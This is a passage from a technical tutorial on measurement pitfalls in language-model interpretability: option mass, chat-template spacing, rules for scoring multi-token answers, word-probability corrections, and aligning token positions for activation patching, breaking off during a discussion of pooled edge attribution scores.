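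Cappelletti and colleagues had already used stems on ordinary multiple-choice tests. They borrowed the method from attacks that start a model's reply with words of agreement. The average gain in accuracy across 14 benchmarks ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. On MMLU, Gemma 2 9B rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, so a score without the stem would have badly understated its ability.

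### Missing separators and shared first tokens

Two models in the table above, Mistral and Falcon, have a different fault. Their chat templates, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, end without a space or line break, so the model has to produce one before it can write a number. Mistral's top token was a bare space on 30 of the 64 items and an answer letter on another 30. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduced the rate of answer letters from 0.469 to 0.016, and the top token became a digit on the other 63 items. Falcon's top token was always a space or a line break. With the added space, its top token was the start of a permitted forecast on 63 of the 64 items.

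The Mistral results show why a researcher should test the two faults separately. Deleting the quoted instruction also reduced the model's rate of letters to 0.016, but this did not solve the problem. The top token was then a bare space on the remaining 63 items, and the median option mass was still only $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$.

The earlier advice against a trailing space applies when the tokenizer has a leading-space token for the answer, as GPT-2 has for " one". The seven models here instead encode a space and a digit as two tokens, so without a separator in the prompt, the digit comes one position after the scored position.

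Moving the space into the answers doesn't help with such tokenizers, because every answer then starts with the same token. Guo and colleagues tried this with G-Eval, a published prompt that asks for a rating of a summary from 1 to 5 and ends at a colon. With a space before each number, the option mass on Qwen3-4B rose from $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to 0.994, but all five ratings had the same first token on all seven models, so a first-token score could not distinguish a 1 from a 5. If the answers must share a first token, the researcher has to score them whole, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does when it patches a model that reads numbers off charts.

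Encoding the answers on their own can hide a failure or create one. Both examples come from tests on 16 items:

| Model and prompt | Option mass, answers encoded alone | Option mass, answers encoded in context |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original prompt | 0.4545 | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Phi-3, with answer stem | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0.933 |

Both tokenizers add the extra space described earlier when they encode an answer alone. Mistral's 0.4545 is the probability of that space, but it can be mistaken for moderate support for the answers. Phi-3's stem already ends in a space and a second one is very unlikely, so a working prompt appears to have failed. Encoding the answers in context corrects both values, but the answers can still share a first token, as Phi-3's did whenever the prompt ended in a line break instead of the stem.

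### When a low option mass does little harm

In Guo and colleagues' data, tokens with almost no probability sometimes still correctly indicated the model's answer. They scored the reader's multiple-choice answers both with a leading space (" A" to " D") and without one ("A" to "D"). In a test on Qwen3-4B, the strings with a space had a median option mass below $10^{-11}$, and none was ever the top token. Yet on the 240 passages of the forecasting test, the two sets of strings gave the same answer on 96 to 98% of rows for each of the three Qwen3 models. The models were about to answer the right question, but in a different token form. Such agreement is not guaranteed, since scoring the wrong forms distorted the results in Jayakumar and Thilak's audit.

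A second case comes from lm-polygraph, a library for estimating how much to trust a model's answers. One of its methods shows the model a question and its own answer, offers "(A) True" and "(B) False", and reads the log-probability of "True". On 500 MMLU questions, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$ on each of the three Qwen3 models. The table gives the average AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones on MMLU and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

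| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "True" | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False" | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" against "B" after an answer stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

Renormalising worked about as well as the stem, without any change to the position. If $M$ is the combined probability of the two words and $R$ is the share that belongs to "True", then

$$\log P(\text{True}) = \log M + \log R.$$

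On Qwen3-4B, the option mass $M$ tended to be lower when the answer was right, which hid the useful signal in the renormalised score $R$. The logit difference between the two words equals $\log \frac{R}{1-R}$, so it doesn't depend on $M$ and would rank the answers exactly as $R$ does. This is good evidence that a logit difference can carry information at a very low option mass. But the forecasts at the original position were also renormalised scores, and they did no better than chance. The option mass was tiny in both tasks, so it could not predict which score would work.

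Many tasks don't have this problem. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, scored Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o both by the first token they generated and by the most probable answer label, and the two accuracies did not differ significantly. A high option mass doesn't imply high accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues varied the prompt format and the number of worked examples for six older models and correlated average option mass with accuracy on MMLU. The rank correlation was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 but −0.84 for curie, a small version of GPT-3.

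### Checks before patching

Guo and colleagues recommend six checks, in this order:

1. Measure the option mass at the scored position. Repeat this for every version of a model, because further training can change it. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), the mass on four answer letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123 after continued training on another corpus, and the model tended to start sentences instead.
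2. Look at the unrestricted top token.
3. Let the model continue from the scored position and read what it writes.
4. Confirm that the answers have different first tokens when encoded in context.
5. Inspect the last characters of the prompt after the chat template has been applied, and try adding a missing space.
6. Try an answer stem, repeat the other checks, and test whether the new score tracks what it is supposed to measure.

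A patching experiment needs the same stem in both the clean and the corrupted prompt, and the resulting map describes the model's behaviour after that stem.

These checks come from model evaluation, and Guo and colleagues did no patching, but the arithmetic of the logit difference also applies to patching. Suppose the two answers have probabilities near $10^{-10}$ and patching an activation raises their logit difference by 3. The activation has affected the relative probability of the two answers, but the model's output will be the same as before. The researcher can claim that the activation carries information about the answer, but not that it controls the output.

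A logit difference can also miss a real effect. A patch might make the model start answering, raising both options' probabilities from $10^{-10}$ to 0.4. The difference between their logits would stay the same, so the map would be blank where the model switches to answering. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses two measures that compare the right answer's logit only with those of the other options. These measures may be sound for the paper's prompts, but neither would reveal such a switch, whereas recording the option mass before and after each patch would.

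For this reason, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) report both logits and probabilities in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They also plot the highest score of any token outside the answers. In one test, they labelled the choices Q, Z, R and X instead of A to D. When they read intermediate layers through the output vectors, some models first gave high scores to A, B, C and D, and switched to the prompt's letters only in a late layer. A comparison limited to Q, Z, R and X would have missed this.

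## Scoring answers of more than one token

Many answers, such as a rare place name or "it was 3 AM", are longer than one token. The model still gives every such answer a probability. It predicts the first token from the prompt, the second from the prompt and the first token, and so on. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ after a prompt $x$, the logarithm of the product is

$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P(a_j \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

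A researcher can read all $n$ terms from one run of the model on the prompt with the answer appended. Combining the terms into one score is harder, because different reasonable rules can rank different answers first.

### Five scoring rules

Suppose answer A has one token with a log-probability of −2.0, and answer B has three tokens with log-probabilities of −1.5, −0.3 and −0.3. After a neutral prompt, one that leaves out the question, the summed log-probabilities are −3.0 for A and −6.0 for B.

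| Rule | A | B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token only | −2.0 | −1.5 | B |
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.1 | A |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −0.7 | B |
| Sum relative to neutral prompt | 1.0 | 3.9 | B |
| First position where the answers differ | −2.0 | −1.5 | B |

Comparing the probabilities of the first tokens shows which answer the model is more likely to start writing. B's first token has a probability of 22% and A's has 14%, but the 22% includes every other text that starts with the same token. After that token, the model completes B only 55% of the time.

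The sum gives the probability that the model writes the whole answer, which is 12% for B and 14% for A. Strictly, this is the probability of one token sequence, and the model could produce the same text through other sequences. Byte-level scoring takes those sequences into account.

The mean measures how predictable the answer's tokens are on average. B's mean of −0.7 corresponds to about 50% per token, but no text the model could write has that probability. The score relative to a neutral prompt measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. Here the question makes A 2.7 times as likely and B about 49 times as likely.

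The last rule is useful when two answers begin with the same token, as " New York" and " New Delhi" do. The researcher adds " New" to the prompt and compares " York" with " Delhi". The log-probability of " New" is part of both sums, so it cancels:

$$\log P(\text{New York}) - \log P(\text{New Delhi}) = \log P(\text{York} \mid \text{New}) - \log P(\text{Delhi} \mid \text{New}).$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary logit difference at a single position. It equals the difference of the sums only when each answer has one token left after the shared opening. If more tokens follow, the rule leaves them out, as the first-token rule does. A and B have no shared opening, so the two rules give the same scores in the table.

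### Length and the number of pieces

Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower an answer's total score. This is harmless if the researcher wants to predict what the model will write, because a long answer is less likely to appear word for word. But it biases the comparison against long answers if the researcher wants to find out which answer the model treats as correct, especially when an answer is long only because the tokenizer splits it into more tokens.

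Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much a string's total log-probability depends on whether it has its own token. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares strings just either side of the vocabulary cutoff. Comparing all strings with and without their own token would be misleading, because BPE gives tokens to frequent strings, which are easier to predict anyway. But BPE adds tokens in order and a vocabulary of 32,000 stops at an arbitrary point, so the last string to get a token is much like the next one in line. They continued the merges past the cutoff to find out which strings would have come next, trained a model with the original vocabulary, and fitted a trend to the log-probabilities of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. A sudden jump at the cutoff is the effect of having a single token.

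In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for those without, a difference of 2.88, or a factor of about 17 in probability. In models with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, a factor of 2.7. That is still more than a quarter of GPT-2 small's mean logit difference in the store task.

Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would show no jump, but in their experiments the jump shrank sharply early in training and then slowly grew. It was about the same size at 340 million parameters as at 850 million. The experiments used mostly small models and only English, so they don't show how large the jump is in current systems. The estimate is also an average over strings near the cutoff, so subtracting it from the score of a particular answer would not be justified.

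Dividing a string's score by its number of tokens can overcorrect for length. If a string just past the cutoff has two tokens, its average score of −10.60 becomes −5.30 per token, compared with −7.72 for the string that has its own token. A disadvantage of 2.88 becomes an advantage of 2.42. This happens because the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict from the earlier ones. After "un" and "bel", for example, there are few plausible alternatives to "ievable".

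Dividing by the number of characters avoids this dependence on the tokenizer but makes the score depend on spelling. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.8 for "yes" and −0.6 for "no". The sum favours "no", but the scores per character are −0.27 and −0.30, which favour "yes" because it has one more letter. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, compares scoring rules on 15 models and reports this effect on BoolQ, a test with yes/no questions. Some models scored slightly higher with character normalisation, although both answers are single tokens and need no correction for length.

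The scoring rule is one of several choices that can change a comparison between models. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, ranked six Norwegian models under two setups. In one, they summed the log-probabilities of whole answer texts and reported accuracy. In the other, they scored answer letters, divided by the number of characters, and reported the right answer's probability. The rank correlation between the two results was −0.6, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. Length normalisation alone can't explain the reversal, because the setups also differed in how they combined the tasks, and dividing by the number of characters doesn't change the score of a one-letter answer.

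### Several wordings of one answer

A right answer can also have a low score because the model would word it differently. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example question "What is the most populous nation in North America?" When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", "Canada" has the higher probability. The model's knowledge is the same, but most of the probability for the right country goes to common names that are not among the options.

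A researcher can add up the probabilities of " Yes" and "Yes", but nobody can list every way of naming a country or describing an event. Holtzman and colleagues therefore score each answer relative to a neutral prompt $x_0$:

$$\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a \mid x_0).$$

This is a form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of how much more likely two things are together than separately. For the prompt "The bar closed because", the neutral prompt is just "because". An unusual wording is improbable after both prompts, so subtracting removes much of its disadvantage.

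They compared the rules on 16 sets of questions without changing the model's outputs. The table gives the largest GPT-3 model's percentage accuracy on four of those sets.

| Test | Sum | Mean per token | Relative to neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| ARC Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |

The neutral-prompt score was the best or tied for best on 62.5 to 87% of the question sets, depending on the model. Holtzman and colleagues suggest reasons for the exceptions. HellaSwag's wrong endings were written by a model and are often odd in themselves. This oddness is the main clue to the right answer, but the neutral-prompt score measures how well the ending fits the beginning. In ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the right answers are often stock phrases, so an answer that is likely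 even without the question is more likely to be right. The neutral-prompt score removes this information.

To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed the questions of COPA, a test of cause and effect. The original asks the model to choose between "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The reversed version uses the prompts "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so" and always scores "the bar closed", so different wordings can't compete for probability. When they changed "3 AM" to "3:30AM", the log-probability of the scored text fell from about −16 to −20 in the original version but stayed at about −12 in the reversed one.

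The results on the whole test are less convincing. All three rules had identical accuracy on the reversed questions, but they had to, because they can differ only when the scored texts differ. Holtzman and colleagues also report that the plain sum does better on the reversed questions, but their figures show this for only four of the eight models. One model had the same accuracy on both versions and three did worse on the reversed one, including the largest, which fell from 85.2 to 83.6%. The neutral-prompt score reached 89.2% for that model on the original questions, so removing the competition did not bring the plain sum up to the same level. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the less natural phrasing of the reversed questions, which is plausible but leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain.

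Wiegreffe and colleagues raised a further objection. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a \mid x)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(x \mid a)}{P(x)},$$

and $P(x)$ is the same for every answer, so the score ranks answers by how likely they make the question. An answer that fits many questions has to spread its probability over all of them, which lowers its score on each. The competition between wordings is then replaced by a competition between questions.

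In their experiments, the neutral-prompt score always raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options. It generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which were both trained to follow instructions and did best with the options listed. Listing the options removed most of the competition. With the options and two worked examples in the prompt, competition could have changed at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' predictions. They recommend showing lettered options to instruction-tuned models and not normalising, but leaving the options out and normalising for models trained only to predict text.

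An interpretability researcher can't always list the candidate answers in the prompt. In an experiment on how a model recalls a capital city, the list would turn the task partly into choosing from the options. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) instead relies on consistent formatting and leading spaces, and makes no correction to the scores. This handles variants such as "Paris" and "PARIS" but not synonyms. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) proposes scoring the question given each answer. In its example, the question is "Who barks?" and the model gives probabilities of 0.3 to "dog", 0.3 to "puppy" and 0.4 to "cat". If only "dog" and "cat" are options, "cat" wins, although words for dogs have 60% of the probability. Scoring the question given each answer removes the effect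 of "puppy", provided the researcher treats the listed answers as equally likely beforehand.

### Words that continue after the answer

Multiplying token probabilities can give the wrong probability for a word. Suppose a tokenizer has a token for " car" but splits " carpet" into " car" and "pet". In some context, the model gives " car" a probability of 0.8 and then gives "pet" a probability of 0.5. Multiplying gives 0.8 for the word "car" and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ for "carpet". The total is 1.2, which is impossible because the next word can't be both. The 0.8 is the probability of any word that starts with the token " car", and half of it belongs to "carpet", so it is too high for the word "car" alone.

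Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, use an extreme case to prove that such totals can exceed 1. If a model is certain of a first token and then certain of a second token that continues the word, the short word and the long word both get a probability of 1. In their other, practical example, GPT-2 splits " matron" into " mat" and "ron", so the product for "matron" can never be higher than the one for "mat", even after "I was a", where "matron" makes far more sense. The same happens whenever one candidate answer is the beginning of another. Wiegreffe and colleagues had to assume that their tests contained no such pair, since otherwise the answers' probabilities could add up to more than 1.

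The problem comes from putting the space at the start of a token. The model doesn't indicate that a word is over until it produces the next one. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction. Let $c$ be the tokens of the context, $w$ the tokens of the word, and $N$ the event that the next token starts a new word or ends the text. The next word is exactly $w$ if the model produces the tokens $w$ and then $N$ occurs. Since the context consists of complete words, we also know that a new word starts after it, so we have to divide by the probability of that:

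$$P(\text{word} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{P(w, N \mid c)}{P(N \mid c)} = P(w \mid c)\,\frac{P(N \mid c, w)}{P(N \mid c)}.$$

The first factor is the usual product of token probabilities. The correction multiplies this product by the chance that a new word starts after the answer and divides it by the chance that a new word starts right after the context. In the example, if a new word is certain to start after both the context and "carpet", the probability of "car" becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, while "carpet" stays at 0.4. The total is 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for all other words.

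The correction needs no extra run of the model, because both chances are sums of next-token probabilities that the model has already computed. The researcher must decide which tokens count as starting a new word. If a full stop may follow the answer, these must include punctuation, or an answer at the end of a sentence will be treated as unfinished. The first word of a text usually has no leading space, so it needs a different sum. Tokenizers that mark the ends of words mostly avoid the problem, although some of them treat the last word of a text or a word before punctuation differently.

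For two answers $a$ and $b$ after the same prompt, the denominator $P(N \mid c)$ is the same and cancels. The corrected difference is

$$\log P(a \mid c) - \log P(b \mid c) + \log \frac{P(N \mid c, a)}{P(N \mid c, b)}.$$

If "car" has a 50% chance of being complete and "bus" has a 99% chance, the last term is −0.68. An ordinary logit difference between " car" and " bus" contains the same error, so the correction also matters for single-token answers. In an answer of several words, the chance after one word is also the chance before the next, so these terms cancel and the researcher has to correct only at the start and end of the whole answer.

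Both papers measured the effect in psycholinguistics, where researchers use a word's surprisal, its negative log-probability, to predict how long people take to read it. Pimentel and Meister recalculated surprisal with the correction for 11 GPT-2 and Pythia models on four sets of English reading times. The fit improved for every model on every set, but by very little. The largest gain, for GPT-2 large on the Provo corpus, was from 2.89 to 3.10 in their measure of how much surprisal helps the prediction. Only three of the 44 improvements were statistically significant individually, although the pooled improvement was significant on all four sets. In a second study, of how well surprisal predicts word length, the correction weakened the correlations. It did not change the conclusions of the earlier research that Pimentel and Meister repeated.

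Oh and Schuler found the opposite effect with Pythia models and two of the same corpora. The correction worsened the fit to reading times, especially for models that had seen only about 256 to 1,000 batches of training data. They suspect that the results differ because the papers' statistical models include different baseline predictors. The correction follows from the definition of a word's probability, so the fit to reading times doesn't affect whether it is right.

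Their other experiment shows how the error can move an effect from one word to another. It used garden-path sentences, which readers at first misunderstand. Without a comma after "left", a reader may take "the room" as the thing that someone left, until the verb "turned" shows that the room is the subject of a new clause. GPT-2 gives a high probability to a comma after "room", so it gives a low probability to any token that starts with a space. The usual calculation includes this low probability in the surprisal of "turned". The correction assigns it to "room", because the likely comma is missing right after that word. With the correction, the estimated slowdown was smaller on the two words after "turned", and the change was significant in all comparisons but one. Oh and Schuler conclude that surprisal underestimates human difficulty with these sentences by more than researchers had thought.

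Neither paper tested the correction in a patching experiment, but Oh and Schuler recommend it for interpretability research that uses word probabilities. They expect the largest changes next to improbable spaces, such as where punctuation is more likely. A researcher who ends a prompt just before such a point should check the tokens that follow each answer before trusting the difference between the answers' scores.

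### The loss of a single output direction

For two single-token answers, the logit difference is the dot product of the final activation with one fixed direction, apart from constants. Longer answers have no such direction, because the model predicts each token from a different activation at a different position. The difference between the sums for B and A in the first example is

$$\log P(B) - \log P(A) = \underbrace{(z_{B_1} - z_A)}_{0.5} + \underbrace{\log P(B_2 \mid x, B_1)}_{-0.3} + \underbrace{\log P(B_3 \mid x, B_1, B_2)}_{-0.3} = -0.1.$$

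Only the first term is a logit difference, because A has no token at the later positions to cancel the normalising terms. Projecting each component's contribution onto the logit-difference direction for $B_1$ and A therefore explains only the first term, which favours B by 0.5, even though the sum favours A. Two answers of equal length have the same problem after the first token where they differ, because the model's input then differs between the two runs and so do the normalising terms.

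The later terms also measure how well the model completes words. Suppose a tokenizer splits " Wellington" into " Well" and "ington", and the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand. The first term depends on whether the model recalls the city. But when the researcher scores "ington", " Well" is already in the input, so the model may need only to complete a familiar name. A patch that disrupts recall can therefore lower the first term and barely change the second, while one that disrupts word completion can do the reverse. In a map of summed scores, a component that completes words may look like one that recalls capitals, so the researcher should also plot each term separately.

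The scoring rule also changes the measured size of a patch's effect. If a patch raises the log-probability of the first token of a three-token answer by 2 and leaves the other log-probabilities unchanged, the sum rises by 2 but the mean rises by only 0.67. Averaging these changes in the mean over prompts therefore gives less weight to long answers. If the researcher patches only the run with the question, the neutral-prompt score changes by the same amount as the plain sum, because the neutral term is constant and cancels when we subtract the unpatched score from the patched one. The two scores may still rank different answers first.

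Interpretability research already uses the mean per token. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) applies it to 14 models and 12 multiple-choice tests, scoring both final answers and predictions read from intermediate layers, partly to find the depth at which the right answer begins to stand out. The tests include HellaSwag, on which the largest GPT-3 model scored highest with the mean, and ARC Easy, on which it scored highest with the sum. The depth may therefore depend partly on the scoring rule, and repeating the readings with summed scores would be an easy way to check.

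For a patching experiment, the first position where two answers differ is usually the best place to measure, because it keeps a single logit difference and a single direction. The researcher adds any shared opening to both the clean and the corrupted prompt, then checks how likely the rest of each answer is after the differing token. If the rest is nearly certain for both answers, the researcher can ignore it with little loss. B would fail this check because the model completes it only 55% of the time. If an answer fails, the researcher can report the summed score alongside the logit difference, or use only single-token answers and accept a narrower choice of words.

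## Building prompt pairs with matching token counts

A single-token answer makes it clear where to read the logits, but activation patching also depends on how the rest of the prompt is tokenized. The usual code copies the activation at one position, say 12, into the same position in another run. This makes sense only if position 12 holds the same word in both prompts, or two words with the same role. If the tokenizer splits a name into more tokens in one prompt than in the other, the tokens after it no longer line up.

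### How one extra token shifts a prompt

Take Nanda's pair of prompts about John and Mary, and rename Mary as Marisol. Suppose the tokenizer keeps " John" whole but splits " Marisol" into " Mar" and "isol". The clean prompt is "When John and Marisol went to the store, John gave the bag to", and in the corrupted prompt Marisol gives the bag. The first ten tokens, up to the comma, are identical. After that the prompts look like this:

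| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | " John" | " Mar" |
| 12 | " gave" | "isol" |
| 13 | " the" | " gave" |
| 14 | " bag" | " the" |
| 15 | " to" | " bag" |
| 16 | (none) | " to" |

Patching by position number copies the activation of " gave" into "isol", the activation of " the" into " gave", and so on. The code raises no error because positions 1 to 15 exist in both prompts.

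The resulting map is wrong in two important places. At position 11, the patch replaces " Mar" with " John" but leaves "isol" in place, so part of the other name can still reach later positions. At the end of the prompt, the clean activation of " to", from which the model predicts the answer, lands on " bag". The corrupted run makes its prediction at position 16, which has no clean counterpart. Positions no longer exchange information after the last attention layer, so a patch at position 15 can't affect a prediction at position 16 from there on. The map would therefore be nearly empty in the late layers at the last word, where Nanda found the decisive information using a matched pair.

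Padding adds filler tokens to the shorter prompt, which makes the two lists equally long but doesn't match words by role. A filler at the end of the clean prompt leaves rows 11 to 15 unchanged and pairs the filler with the corrupted prompt's " to". A filler at the start moves every clean token one place to the right, which lines up the words after the name but misaligns the ten tokens before it. A filler right before the second " John" would line up everything else, but it would sit in the middle of the sentence, where fillers rarely if ever appeared in the model's training data.

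A researcher could instead count token positions from the start for words before the name and from the end for words after it. This pairs words that have the same role in both prompts, but a smaller problem remains because GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's vector at the input. An activation copied from position 15 to position 16 may therefore carry the wrong position with it. Using two prompts with the same number of tokens avoids this.

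A researcher can check a prompt pair by printing the two token lists side by side. The lists should have the same length and differ only where a word was swapped. Equal length alone does not guarantee that the tokens line up. If the name is one token longer in one prompt and the object is one token longer in the other, the totals match but every token between the two words is shifted by one position.

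### What the model has to do with a split name

Even when every other word is aligned, neither piece of " Marisol" corresponds to " John", because neither is a whole name. In models like GPT-2, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the activations at " Mar" are the same however the name continues. The network can first represent the full name at "isol", and only after attention has brought in information from " Mar".

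A whole name doesn't need that step. The token ID of " John" identifies the name before the first layer runs, while the vector for "isol" at that stage identifies only a word ending. A patching map may therefore show the decisive information at a later layer for split names than for whole ones, although the model identifies the bag's recipient in the same way.

The model may also produce a name differently when it spans several tokens. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small relies on a group of attention heads, which move information between positions. From the last word of the prompt, these "name movers" attend to the right name and copy it to the output. This works for " Mary" because the position that identifies the name also holds the token to be copied. But " Marisol" is split into " Mar" and "isol", and the full name is available only at "isol", so a head that copied the token there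 would output the wrong piece. The model has to output " Mar" first, and an experiment on single-token names can't show how it does that.

### The single-token filter

The simplest remedy is the single-token filter, which removes every word that the tokenizer splits. Each name in the store sentences is therefore one token, so any name can replace any other without changing the positions of the other tokens in the prompt.

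The filter biases the sample towards frequent words, because BPE is more likely to merge frequent strings into single tokens. Even so, by Land and Meister's count for cl100k, it would remove 6,216 of the 10,000 most frequent English words, and presumably a larger share of rarer words.

The filter can even determine which models a researcher studies. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) allowed only single-token numbers in their addition problems. They ran these problems on Llama 3.1 but not on Qwen2.5, whose tokenizer splits most two- and three-digit numbers.

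How much the bias matters depends on whether models process frequent and rare words differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task, in which a model given a sequence such as A B C D … A B C should continue with D. They sorted the vocabulary of the Pythia models into four bands by token frequency in the training data. For each band, and for a control sample drawn in proportion to frequency, they searched for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that can do the task by itself. Three searches per condition on each of five models produced 75 circuits.

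The circuits from different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped on the other bands. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models process frequent and rare tokens differently, although their test could have missed accuracy differences of about 1 to 3 percentage points.

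This partly reassures users of the filter, but the experiment tested only single tokens, so even its rarest items would have passed the filter. The task also requires no knowledge of what the tokens mean. Frequency may matter more in other tasks, and Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier findings that it affects how models reason with numbers.

If the tokenizer's training text contained few names from some community, the filter will remove most of that community's names and keep only the most common ones. Without the filter, though, a comparison between two groups of people could become a comparison between single-token and multi-token names. A researcher studying social bias should count the names in each group before and after filtering, and compare the frequencies of the remaining names.

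### Swapping words of equal length

Positions stay aligned if the two swapped words have the same number of tokens, even if each word has more than one. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared such swaps with the main alternative, adding random noise to the vectors of the important tokens. Adding noise doesn't change the tokens, so it can't shift positions and works on words of any length.

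For factual questions, they collected 145 pairs of prompts with different answers and the same number of GPT-2 tokens. In one example, they replaced "The Eiffel Tower" in "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "The Colosseum", which changes the answer from Paris to Rome. They then restored clean activations at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers, which process each position separately. They restored several neighbouring layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they used noise, but the peak was barely visible with equal-length swaps. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored.

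This gap doesn't show which method is right, and it isn't always in the same direction. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swaps gave the sharper peak, by up to a factor of four. Zhang and Nanda's case against noise rests on what it does inside the network. In the task with John and Mary, they looked at how the name movers divided their attention:

| Condition | What the name movers attended to |
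|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0.58 on the right name |
| Equal-length swap | Same pattern, with the two names' roles exchanged |
| Noise | 0.26 on the right name, 0.21 on the other |

After a swap, the model still solved the task but with a different answer. After noise, the heads no longer attended consistently to either name. The next test restored the clean values of an earlier group of heads that largely controls the name movers. On a scale where 0 is the corrupted run and 1 is the clean run, the logit difference recovered to 1.04 after a swap but only to 0.49 after noise, so noise had evidently damaged something besides the information under study.

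The damage also affects which components a researcher finds. In another task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The two methods identified mostly different attention heads on this task, and the heads found with swaps agreed well with earlier studies.

Zhang and Nanda call their explanation tentative, and their largest model had 6 billion parameters. They recommend equal-length swaps wherever possible and accept noise as a fallback when the tokens can't be aligned. That order also seems right to me for prompts with split words. Noise distorts the computation, but patching by index across a shifted prompt is worse because it compares unrelated words.

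Tokens in the same position can play different roles even when two prompts have equal length. For example, " New York" and " Wellington" may both have two tokens, if the tokenizer splits " Wellington" into " Well" and "ington". Swapping them keeps the later words in the same positions but pairs the complete word " New" with the fragment " Well". A stricter filter can also require both words or phrases to split in the same way. For the task with years, Zhang and Nanda kept only years that GPT-2's tokenizer divides into two halves, such as "17" and "45", and then changed the second half.

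Which word is swapped matters as much as how many tokens it has. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name, patching missed at least two of the three name movers. When they replaced the two names in the opening clause with unrelated ones, patching with logit difference as the metric found all three. Both pairs of prompts were aligned token for token, but patching traced different information in each.

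### Patching at the last token of a word

If there is no word of equal length, a researcher can match words by their last tokens. In the Marisol example, the researcher would patch the clean activation at " John" into "isol", the one at " gave" into " gave", and so on to the end. The last token is a reasonable choice because no earlier token can contain information about the whole word.

The weakness is that this leaves " Mar" unpatched, and later words can attend to it directly. Using factual questions, Zhang and Nanda patched the MLP layers at every position and divided the effect at the subject's last token by the effect at its middle tokens. This ratio gives an idea of how much the earlier tokens can matter.

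| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-length swap | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token clearly has the largest effect when measured by probability, but when measured by logit difference, its effect is only slightly larger than that of the other tokens with swaps and smaller with noise. A map restricted to the last token would therefore miss a good part of the effect. Many of these subjects consist of several words, so the ratios may be different for a single word split into several tokens. The remedy is to patch all of a word's tokens together when both words have the same number of tokens, and to report the last-token result as partial when they don't.

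### Pooling positions and its two errors

Automatic searches for circuits often avoid the need to align token positions across prompts by ignoring positions. They score each connection between two components at every position and add up the scores, so prompts of any length can contribute to the same total. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) examines the drawbacks of this approach.

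They built on edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching every connection separately. For a connection $e$ from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$g(e) \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ and $z_u^*$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the metric $M$, usually a logit difference, with respect to the input of $v$. The score is large if the output of $u$ changes a lot between the prompts and the metric is sensitive to that change.

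Scores can be positive or negative, and this creates two possible errors when we pool them. Here are three invented connections in a prompt of five tokens:

| Connection | Score at each position | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 0, −5, 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

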